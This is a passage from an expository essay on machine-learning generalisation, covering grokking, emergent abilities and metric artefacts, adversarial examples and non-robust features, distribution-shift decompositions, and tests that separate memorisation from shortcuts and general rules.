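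All three theories rely on weight decay, so they can't fully explain grokking. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, and suspect that training favours efficient circuits even without weight decay, though less strongly. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that groks with no weight decay. In that model too, learning the useful feature and scoring well are separate events, because leftover contributions from irrelevant parts of the input can keep test accuracy down even when the feature has nearly the right strength.

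### Discovering a rule or sharpening it

If the circuit forms before the jump, it may be possible to find it before then. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, extracted working adders from networks that could not add. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and were trained on sums modulo 97. For each neuron, Swaroop identified the strongest frequency and its phases, which are how far the waves are shifted along the number line. Swaroop then replaced the learned weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and phases.

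The most striking result was 95.8% accuracy from idealised versions of networks that scored only 0.40% themselves. However, those networks had trained with 30% of their labels wrong, and they never grokked. The networks with correct labels are more relevant to the timing of the jump:

| Training labels and stage | Trained network | Idealised version |
|---|---|---|
| All correct, just after memorising | 0.0% | 85.2% |
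| All correct, end of training | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 30% wrong, just after memorising | 0.1% | 67.6% |
| 30% wrong, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The same procedure gave about 1% on random weights, which is chance level, so it does not create the ability from nothing. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has instead of discovering it.

I would put it slightly more weakly, because the procedure adds knowledge that the network did not have.

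The procedure assumes that the right weights are clean waves of equal strength. When Swaroop kept each neuron's learned strength and bias, accuracy just after memorisation was much lower, between 37% and 63%. It can also miss a real ability. Networks with a different activation function, tanh, learned to add with 99.6% accuracy, but their idealised versions scored about 1%. All of these results come from one task and one basic design.

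The result is compatible with Nanda's timeline, in which the key frequencies played no part during memorisation. Nanda and colleagues measured how much a transformer's outputs depended on those frequencies, whereas Swaroop looked for patterns in the weights of a simpler network, and a pattern can exist in the weights before the outputs depend on it. "Sharpening" therefore describes the jump better than "discovery", at least for this task. Still, a network that gets every new sum wrong has not learned to add in the sense used here, because emergent generalisation requires correct answers.

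### Abilities that appear with size

Language models can also seem to gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On a test of word meaning in context, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than chance, but a later model, PaLM, beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change in design.

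In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^10:

| Accuracy per digit | Wrong digits per answer, on average | Answers fully correct |
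|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but a score that counts only perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this jump. If answers are ten digits long, a model with 50% accuracy per digit has about a 91% chance of getting no fully correct answers on 100 questions, so it would probably look unable to do the task.

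Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 outputs by how many digits were wrong, and the improvement with model size became smooth. With larger tests, even the small models scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They acknowledge that real errors are not independent, since one missed carry can spoil several digits, but the simple formula still matched the general shape of the published curves.

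Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress. They considered this explanation incomplete because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which don't require a long string of correct digits. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. When they gave the language model LaMDA credit for the probability it assigned to the right option, its apparent jumps in ability disappeared.

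The scoring objection is about the shape of the curve and doesn't show whether a model has learned a rule. Accuracy per digit could improve smoothly because the model memorises better or because it has a general method that becomes more reliable. Going from 11% to 60% is also a real gain for someone who needs the whole number to be right.

### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Later work found that scoring explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on a similar test called C-Eval. Performance began to improve only once the loss from general text training fell below a threshold, and two continuous measures showed the same turning point as accuracy. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes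 a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, so the threshold in that case depends on the model's design.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed that chance plays a large part in sudden gains. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually. Someone who trained only one network at each size could easily see a sudden jump, because one network happened to fail and the next succeeded.

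There was also a real threshold, but it came earlier. Single-layer networks never succeeded at 40 digits, although they were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. In the experiments that varied depth, successful networks first appeared at three layers, well below the depth at which most seeds succeeded.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, linked some jumps in ability to a change inside the model. They studied many training checkpoints of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the correct next number stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. At the same time, the model learned new attention patterns, which determine what earlier text it draws on. Copying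 those patterns into the checkpoint before the jump gave it most of the ability.

The timing varied with the random seed, but larger models learned the patterns earlier on average. If researchers looked only at the end of training, an ability would therefore seem to appear at a certain model size. The intervention is good evidence that the mechanism changed, but weaker evidence about how far the new ability extends, because the main analysis used a single prompt for each task.

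### Rules without jumps and jumps without rules

A network can learn a general rule without a delayed jump. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training pairs for modular addition, training and test loss fell together. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes the delay as a race between memorisation and generalisation. It cites earlier work in which a network generalised immediately because its inputs were already arranged on a circle. Truong and colleagues found no delay in any of 15 runs on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. A delay therefore depends on how quickly a network can memorise, as well as on what it eventually learns.

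Several abrupt changes can also average out into a smooth curve. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) raises this possibility for models that acquire many abilities at once. It also argues that a sharp change in a score does not by itself imply a new ability.

A network's score on MMLU can jump without the network having found a rule. Zhao and colleagues partly reset a small language model with 80 different seeds and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near 0% and others scored 25% or more, but random guessing among four options gives 25%. Much of the gap came from learning to reply in the required format, so a copy could go from near 0% to 25% without knowing any of the answers.

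A shortcut could produce the same kind of jump. If a network at hospital A suddenly began to use the metal marker, its accuracy on held-out scans from that hospital could jump to 90% without the network learning anything about the disease. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent new ability persists across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the test data, and whether the mechanism inside the model has changed. A new metric would make little difference for the marker network, but testing it on a subset of healthy patients with markers would expose the shortcut.

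## Can a predictive pattern that people cannot see be real?

Anyone who looked at the scans from hospital A could have spotted the metal marker and asked why it was there. But networks also use patterns that people can't see, and nobody can judge by looking whether those patterns have anything to do with the disease. Much of what researchers know about such patterns comes from images they altered to make networks fail.

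### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly to matter to a person, but enough to make a network give a different answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reproduces the best-known case, in which researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

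To make such an image, an attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's score for a chosen wrong label. The attacker then adjusts the pixels slightly to raise that score and repeats the process many times, keeping the image within a fixed distance ε of the original.

An image made to fool one network often fools others with different designs and training sets, and they often give it the same wrong label. Many researchers first attributed such errors to overfitting, but noise peculiar to one training set would not cause networks trained on other data to make the same mistake.

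Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks work by changing features that really do predict the label. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature f turn an image x into a number. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

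average of [the minimum of y·f(x + δ) over all changes δ no larger than ε] > 0

A non-robust, or fragile, feature is useful but fails this condition.

A feature can be both very predictive and very fragile. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is, on average, 0.02 brighter than the overall mean in cats and 0.02 darker in dogs, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. Guessing from a single pixel is right 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so guessing from the average is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.04 in the wrong direction cuts that to 2.3%, even though the shift is only 4% of each pixel's standard deviation.

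### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They chose a new label for each training image. In one version they chose it at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, so that every dog became a "frog".
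3. They altered each image very slightly, until the network gave it the new label.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on only the altered images with their new labels.
5. They tested the new network on normal photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks full of dogs labelled as frogs. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of normal photographs correctly in the random version and 43.7% in the fixed version, where guessing would give 10%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

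The lower score, from the fixed version, is the better evidence. When the labels are random, an attack can add a faint trace of a visible feature, such as a frog's green colour, and the new network can learn from that. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) checked for this by training a simple classifier on robust features alone. The classifier scored 23.5% on normal photographs after training on the random version, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed version. The fixed rule pairs a dog's visible features with the label "frog", so a network that relied on visible features would get nearly every normal photograph wrong.

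### Training without the fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. They first trained a robust network by adversarial training, in which the network learns to classify images correctly even after they have been altered to fool it. For each training image, they then took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in the robust network's last internal layer. They gave this rebuilt image the training image's label. It should contain the features the robust network uses, while anything else in it has no connection with the label. As a control, they repeated the process with an ordinary network.

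| Training | Accuracy on normal photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust images gave a network with some resistance to attack, so vulnerability to attack must depend partly on the data. Accuracy fell by almost 10 points, but it also fell by 7.6 points in the control, which kept the fragile features, so much of the loss probably comes from rebuilding the images. The 4.4-point accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training on the original images better indicates how much the fragile features contribute.

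Medical images contain fragile features too. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of small medical images. Networks that could learn only from fragile features scored 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.2% on tissue slides, where it gives 11%. On unaltered tissue slides, an ordinary network scored 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. When the researchers blurred the slides, added noise or otherwise degraded them, the ordinary network averaged 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. Four of the five sets showed this reversal. The corruptions were artificial, so the results don't show how either network would do at a new hospital.

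A feature that helps on average can still mislead in particular cases. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared an ordinary network with a robust one on 50,000 unaltered photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the robust one alone was right on 4.3%. Filtering out fine detail corrected the ordinary network on 31.8% of the photographs that only the robust network had got right, which suggests that fine detail had misled it. But this group contained only photographs that the ordinary network had got wrong, so almost any change to the images could only raise its score. The same selection effect may help explain why cropping 2% off the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group, but others replaced them and its size barely changed.

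### Did the first network leak its answers?

The relabelling experiment used a network trained on correct labels to alter the images. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that this just passes that network's knowledge to the new one, a process called distillation. Wallace showed that this can happen without altered images. He briefly trained a network to 63.1% accuracy, had it label its own training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on those images and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on normal photographs. He also had a network that recognised handwritten digits label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothes with these labels then read 91% of real digits correctly.

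In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), the original team of Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that the second network learns something from the first, but argued that it can only be features. The experiment works when the two networks have different designs, so the second is not copying the first's parameters. If the first network had been sensitive only to meaningless quirks, the second would have learned those quirks and failed on normal photographs. Wallace's result fits this account. If the first network labels green pictures as frogs, a second network trained on its mistakes still learns that green goes with "frog", which is often true.

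Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, provided the best test of this reply by building attacks that exploit only quirks. Nakkiran altered each image so that it fooled the target network but not ten others trained for the same task. These attacks fooled a freshly trained network at most 1.7% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks did so 52% to 83% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of attack. A new network could follow the fragile features and label a normal dog "dog", or follow the visible ones and label it "frog":

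| Attack used to alter the images | Limit on the change | Labels a dog "dog" | Labels a dog "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Total change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary | Change per pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Quirks only | Total change | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Quirks only | Change per pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The first network had given all these images their new labels, so if leaking its answers were enough to teach the new network, the quirk-based images should have worked too. They taught the new network almost nothing about normal photographs. Distillation therefore describes how information passes from one network to the other, but doesn't show that the features are useless. The table also limits what Ilyas and colleagues can claim, because some adversarial examples are only quirks, as they agree, and the new network followed the visible features more often than the fragile ones under the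 per-pixel limit.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, distinguished two ways of building fragile features. An ensemble adds up many weak features, like the 10,000 pixels above. A containment mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose a network measures how floppy an animal's ears are, but its measurement also includes a quantity that hardly varies in normal photographs and is easy for an attacker to change. The measurement predicts the label because of the ears, and the other quantity, which makes it vulnerable to attack, could be removed without losing anything useful. Engstrom and colleagues replied that containments can't explain their fixed-label result, because an attack would change only the useless part. The ears would stay the same but be paired with the wrong label, so the new network would fail on normal photographs.

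### Signal, noise and artefacts

These experiments show that some fragile features predict labels on new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that such features belong to the data, while sceptics suspected they were noise. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that the features could instead be artefacts, which are reproducible patterns that arise when a measuring or processing method interacts with the world.

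The Doppler effect is one of Buckner's examples. A train approaches at 30 metres per second while its horn sounds at 400 hertz. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so a person on the platform hears 400 × 340/(340 − 30), or about 439 hertz, as the train approaches and about 368 hertz once it has passed. A listener who didn't know about the effect would conclude that the horn had changed its note, but one who did could use the two notes to calculate the train's speed.

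The Gibbs overshoot is closer to what a network does, because it comes from processing. Take a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, and approximate it with a sum of smooth waves:

(4/π) × (sin x + sin 3x/3 + sin 5x/5 + …)

Near each jump the sum overshoots the signal. With five waves it peaks at about 1.18, one-twentieth of a cycle after the jump. With 125 waves the peak moves to one five-hundredth of a cycle after the jump, but its height is still about 1.18. The overshoot is therefore an excellent guide to where the jump is, but not to the signal's value there. Buckner imagines applying this method to a heart recording, where the overshoot might help someone time the beats but could cause serious mistakes for someone calibrating a pacemaker from the voltage.

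Buckner acknowledges that this raises a problem. If "artefact" means an unwanted pattern, the same overshoot is an artefact for one user and not for the other. It is better to separate a pattern's origin, which is a matter of fact, from whether the pattern suits a purpose. Judged by its origin, the overshoot is an artefact for both users, but only one of them has a reason to remove it.

Buckner would sort features with three cuts:

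1. Is the feature predictive? Held-out tests can answer this.
2. Can people recognise it? Buckner equates this with robustness, though the two could come apart. A complicated relation between distant parts of an image might survive every small change and still mean nothing to a person.
3. If people cannot recognise it, is it an inherent pattern in the data or an artefact?

A pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell where most people have three, and a bird may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people find "green" more natural than "grue" because evolution shaped their sense of similarity. Buckner points out that this is a reason to trust the features we notice, but no reason to think the others are useless to science.

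Buckner's more speculative example is protein folding. An early version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had just won an international competition by a wide margin. Buckner supposes, for the sake of argument, that such networks might depend on patterns spread along the whole protein chain. These patterns would be predictive but beyond human understanding, like the fragile features in photographs. If so, biologists would need to know whether the patterns were artefacts before relying on them. A later section covers what AlphaFold has learned.

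Some image-generating networks used to leave a faint checkerboard artefact in their pictures. Researchers traced it to a setting that controls how the network enlarges an image, and they could then reduce it. Nobody has a comparable explanation for most fragile features.

### Agreement between different methods

Until such a theory exists, Buckner proposes triangulation, a method from sociology. Researchers study the same question using several very different methods, none of them fully reliable, and give more weight to an answer if all the methods independently produce it.

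Agreement between methods is much stronger evidence that a pattern is inherent in the data when the methods are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method finds a pattern 90% of the time if it is inherent and 30% of the time if it is an artefact. If five independent methods all find the pattern, the odds that it is inherent go up by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the five methods share the design that produces the artefact, so that they all find the pattern or all miss it, their agreement raises the odds by a factor of only 3.

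Networks usually have a lot in common. Crawford and colleagues tested whether an attack that fooled one network also changed the outputs of four copies trained from different random seeds. At a small attack strength, about 40% of successful attacks barely changed the copies' outputs, which suggests that these attacks exploited quirks of a single network. At a larger strength, only 0.2% of successful attacks had so little effect on the copies. This test is a good way to find quirks, but it can't distinguish a feature of the data from an artefact of the design that all the copies shared.

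There is evidence that shared data and design can produce agreement of this kind. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study how networks store more features than they have independent directions for. A network with room for two directions can fit three features by setting them 120° apart, but raising one feature by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can exploit this interference. In small artificial networks, the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike. Networks trained on similar data develop similar arrangements, so two networks can share a weakness because they compressed similar data in a similar way. Stevinson and colleagues regard interference as one sufficient cause of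 adversarial examples, alongside others.

A fairer triangulation would vary the method much more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) did something close to this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and one with only fragile features, and trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The others needed no labels and included filling in hidden parts of an image and removing noise from it. Networks trained on the robust version kept at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieved on normal images, whichever method was used. Networks trained on the fragile version kept only 31% under the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

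That result counts against the view that fragile features are as broadly useful as visible ones. It is weaker evidence that fragile features are artefacts, because Li and colleagues extracted them from a network trained with labels, which gave training with labels an advantage. A method can also miss a real pattern, as human eyes miss some of the colours in a bird's feathers. Agreement between very different methods is therefore more informative than disagreement.

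### Real patterns with a local cause

Confounders do not fit neatly into Buckner's scheme. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to one scanner, and that scanner leaves a trace in every image that is too faint for people to see. The trace predicts disease on held-out scans, so it passes the scheme's first test. The network did not create the trace, since it was in the images before training began. It is both an artefact of the scanner and an inherent pattern in the data. Its link with disease is also real, because the hospital's way of assigning patients causes it, but the link holds only where patients are assigned that way.

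Triangulation across methods would give the wrong answer in this case. A network designed for photographs, a generative classifier and a simple statistical model could all find the trace in hospital A's scans, but however different their designs, their agreement would show only that the trace is in those scans. An artefact can also be more dependable than a confounder. The Gibbs overshoot appears whenever someone uses the same sum of waves to approximate a signal with a jump, whereas the scanner's trace could stop predicting disease next week if the hospital changed its schedule.

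To rely on a real pattern somewhere new, researchers therefore also need to know what causes it and whether that cause operates there. This means triangulation has to use different data sources as well as different methods. If networks trained separately at hospitals with different scanners, routines and patients all learn the same pattern, one hospital's schedule cannot explain it, though a practice that all the hospitals share still could.

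## Which tests tell a change in the data from a principle never learned?

A network may do worse at a new hospital simply because more of the patients there are of the kinds it already got wrong most often. Before testing which rule the network learned, researchers can calculate from its errors how much of the drop in performance this change in patients explains.

### Tracing a drop in accuracy

Suppose a network makes errors on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. At home, 80% of patients are younger, so the overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. Abroad, only 40% are younger. If the error rate within each group stays the same, the overall error there will be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. If the observed error abroad is 20%, the mix of patients accounts for six of the twelve extra points. The other six must come from worse performance within at least one group.

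Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the general form. Let e(x) be the average error on patients with input x. Then the error abroad minus the error at home equals

[average of e-home over patients abroad − average of e-home over patients at home] + [average of (e-abroad − e-home) over patients abroad]

The first bracket is the part due to changed inputs, and the second is the part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so if x is the complete input, the network's error on x can change only if the labels that go with x change. If x is instead a coarse group such as "younger" or "older", the second bracket also includes any change in who belongs to that group.

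The split depends on the order of the steps. Say the errors abroad are 8% for younger patients and 28% for older ones, which gives the observed 20%. At the home mix, those errors would give 12%, so the changed relation would account for only four points and the mix for eight. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two sets of errors on a shared population instead. It gives each kind of patient a weight proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its shares at home and abroad. In the example, the shared population is 64% younger and 36% older:

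| Step | Younger/older | Errors in each group | Overall error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 80/20 | 5% and 20% | 8.0% | |
| Move to the shared mix | 64/36 | 5% and 20% | 10.4% | +2.4 |
| Switch to the errors abroad | 64/36 | 8% and 28% | 15.2% | +4.8 |
| Move to the mix abroad | 40/60 | 8% and 28% | 20.0% | +4.8 |

The mix now accounts for 7.2 points and the changed relation for 4.8. All three ways of accounting add up to twelve points, and nothing in the data makes one more correct than the others.

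Real inputs have too many features to sort into groups by hand. Cai and colleagues therefore train a second classifier to guess whether a case came from the training or the test data, and give the most weight to cases it cannot classify confidently. The result can guide repairs. They trained a model to predict employment from census data on people aged 25 or under, then tested it on the general population. About 17 points of the drop in accuracy came from inputs that were rare or absent in training, and retraining on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

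The method requires inputs that occur in both the training data and the new data. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that without this overlap, the usual measure of concept shift can take any value, because the training data do not determine a label for an input that never occurs in them. They pair training cases with similar new cases and compare the labels within each pair. This gives a definite number, but it depends on the chosen measure of distance and partly reflects differences between the paired inputs.

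An average can also hide a large drop in accuracy for a small group. Singh and colleagues imagine a model for predicting hospital readmissions whose accuracy falls from 85% to 83% at a second hospital. If the whole drop comes from a tenth of the patients, accuracy for that group has fallen by 20 points. Their method therefore first checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a set tolerance in any sizeable subgroup, and only then looks for the variables responsible.

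This arithmetic doesn't show whether the network learned the right rule. The marker network's error rate was 10% at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, both on scans with a marker and on scans without one. Half the scans at each hospital had a marker. If the marker is treated as the input, the decomposition attributes the entire 40-point increase in error to a change in the relation between the marker and the label. A network that used the faint shadow would have lost no accuracy under the same shift.

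The split even depends on which features of the input a network extracts. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use from satellite images, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained to extract features that look alike in old and new images. For the ordinary network, changed features accounted for about 7.4 points of the drop and a changed relation for almost none. For the other, changed features accounted for 1.7 points and a changed relation for 5.3. The special training had mostly shifted the loss from changed features to a changed relation, and the network did no better on the new images.

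### When one hidden cause moves everything

Cai and colleagues also trained an employment model on people in West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, and tested it in Maryland, where it was 61% accurate. Their decomposition attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, and about 2 to changed inputs. But the researchers had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

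A difference in who lives in each state had shown up as a changed relation because the records lacked one variable. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that this is the normal situation, and that it is worse when the missing variable is a confounder. An invented example shows why. Suppose 60% of smokers cough and 30% have a certain disease, while 10% of non-smokers cough and 5% have it. Within each group, coughing and the disease are unrelated. The records include the cough but not the smoking:

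| | Home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers (not recorded) | 20% | 60% |
| Patients who cough, P(X) | 20% | 40% |
| Patients with the disease, P(Y) | 10% | 20% |
| Disease among patients who cough, P(Y\|X) | 20% | 27.5% |
| Cough among patients with the disease, P(X\|Y) | 40% | 55% |

Only the share of smokers differs between the patients at home and abroad, but covariate shift, label shift, concept shift and conditional shift all occur at once. Recording who smokes would correct the predicted risks, but reweighting the home patients to match the share who cough abroad would not.

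A hidden confounder can reverse a trend. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with the input inside every environment, but a simple regression on the pooled data showed it falling. Three methods designed for new environments gave much the same wrong result. Adding each environment's typical inputs to the regression corrected the direction of the trend.

The argument that this can happen is stronger than the evidence that it does happen in real data. Reddy and colleagues measured all four kinds of shift in eight tabular datasets, including hospital readmissions and food-stamp claims, and found every kind in every dataset. They take this as a sign of hidden confounding, though several unrelated changes could produce the same pattern. Their estimates of concept shift are also too large to take literally, because seven of the eight exceed 1.8 and a yes-or-no label carries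 at most one bit of information.

Their theory does explain why a model can do better in new environments when it also uses variables that don't cause the outcome, even though using only causes seems safer. The best of their methods averaged 77.0% in new environments with all the variables and 69.9% with only those that were clearly causes. Variables that don't cause the outcome can stand in for a confounder that nobody recorded, so a model that relies on them may still have learned something useful elsewhere.

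When there is a hidden confounder, the two parts of the decomposition still add up correctly, but they no longer correspond to separate causes with separate remedies. A "changed relation" does not necessarily mean that anything about the disease has changed. Researchers have to test the network to find out what it learned.

### Six tests

Recall, shortcuts and general rules lead to different results in six kinds of test:

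| Test | Recall of training cases | Shortcut | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy with training-set similarity | Accuracy falls as cases become less familiar | Accuracy depends on whether the cue still holds | Accuracy stays level among equally hard cases |
| Change one part of the input | The old answer persists, or errors are erratic | The answer follows the cue | The answer changes exactly as the true rule requires |
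| Remove the evidence that should matter | Success continues if the remainder identifies the case | Success continues if the cue remains | Accuracy falls to what the remaining evidence supports |
| Retrain without the case and its close relatives | Success disappears | Success continues if other examples contain the cue | Success continues if enough examples remain |
| Use data that did not exist during training | Success is limited to cases that resemble old ones | Success continues while the cue's cause operates | Success continues wherever the rule applies |
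| Inspect the mechanism | Outputs depend on stored details of particular cases | Outputs depend on a trace of the cue | Outputs depend on steps that compute the rule |

These predictions are for pure cases. A network that recalls some answers and works out others will give mixed results, so its average over all test cases can match none of the columns. Each test can also go wrong in its own way.

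### Accuracy on unfamiliar cases

Chess suits the similarity test because the rules are the same in every position, however unfamiliar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked language models for the best move in 500 positions of each of three kinds. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games. Less familiar ones came from ten random moves by each side and were not in the database. For the least familiar, the researchers scattered pieces at random. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings:

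| Illegal moves | Familiar | Less familiar | Scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

A program that had fully learned which moves are legal would show no such trend, and Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess network, made no illegal moves. But recall alone does not explain the results either, because Gemini gave a legal move in almost 92% of positions that were absent from the database of master games. It must have learned something that carries over to new positions. More reasoning also helped another model, GPT-5, considerably in every kind of position, although the relative improvement was smallest where the pieces were scattered.

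Part of the trend may have causes other than familiarity. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their three kinds of position also differ in material and tactical character. In the scattered positions, for example, the side to move may start in check, which makes most moves illegal. The researchers also counted answers in invalid notation as illegal moves. These answers made up nearly half of Claude's illegal-move total, though the trend was similar in a second notation.

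The same problem affects any comparison in which unfamiliar cases are also harder. Suppose a model recalls nothing and is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If 90% of the familiar cases are easy but only 40% of the unfamiliar ones are, it will score 91.5% on the familiar cases and 74% on the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy would fall as cases became less similar to the training data, which would look like evidence of memorisation. Comparing cases of equal difficulty removes this effect, if difficulty can be measured independently of the model.

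A test can also use the wrong measure of similarity. Two texts may share no long run of words and still contain the same argument, and two proteins with different sequences may have nearly the same shape. A case that looks distant by the chosen measure can therefore closely resemble a training example, and a model that merely recalls that example will seem to generalise. Later studies of drug binding show how much the results depend on whether the comparison is between proteins, drugs, or the ways the two fit together.

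### Changing or removing part of the input

An intervention test changes the input directly, so developers don't have to wait for unusual cases. A developer at hospital B could digitally add a marker to a healthy patient's scan. If the diagnosis switches to "sick", the network uses the marker. Erasing the shadow from a sick patient's scan should change the diagnosis if the network relies on the shadow. Researchers have tested drug-binding models in the same way, by mutating the site where the drug attaches.

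The difficulty is that an altered input is itself out of distribution. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) provide a way to see how much this matters in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs: without watermarks, with a faint watermark on half of each class, and with the watermark on 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats. They then tested every network on all three versions. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so guessing gives 0.5.

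| Training photographs | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the bottom row had never seen a watermark, so they cannot have learned it as a shortcut. Watermarks still lowered their score from 0.90 to 0.87, and to 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. Someone who tested only these networks might have wrongly concluded that they relied on watermarks. The score in the top row fell much further, from 0.92 to 0.79, while the score in the middle row, where the networks had seen watermarks with no link to the animal, did not fall. Together, these results are convincing evidence that the networks in the top row had learned the shortcut.

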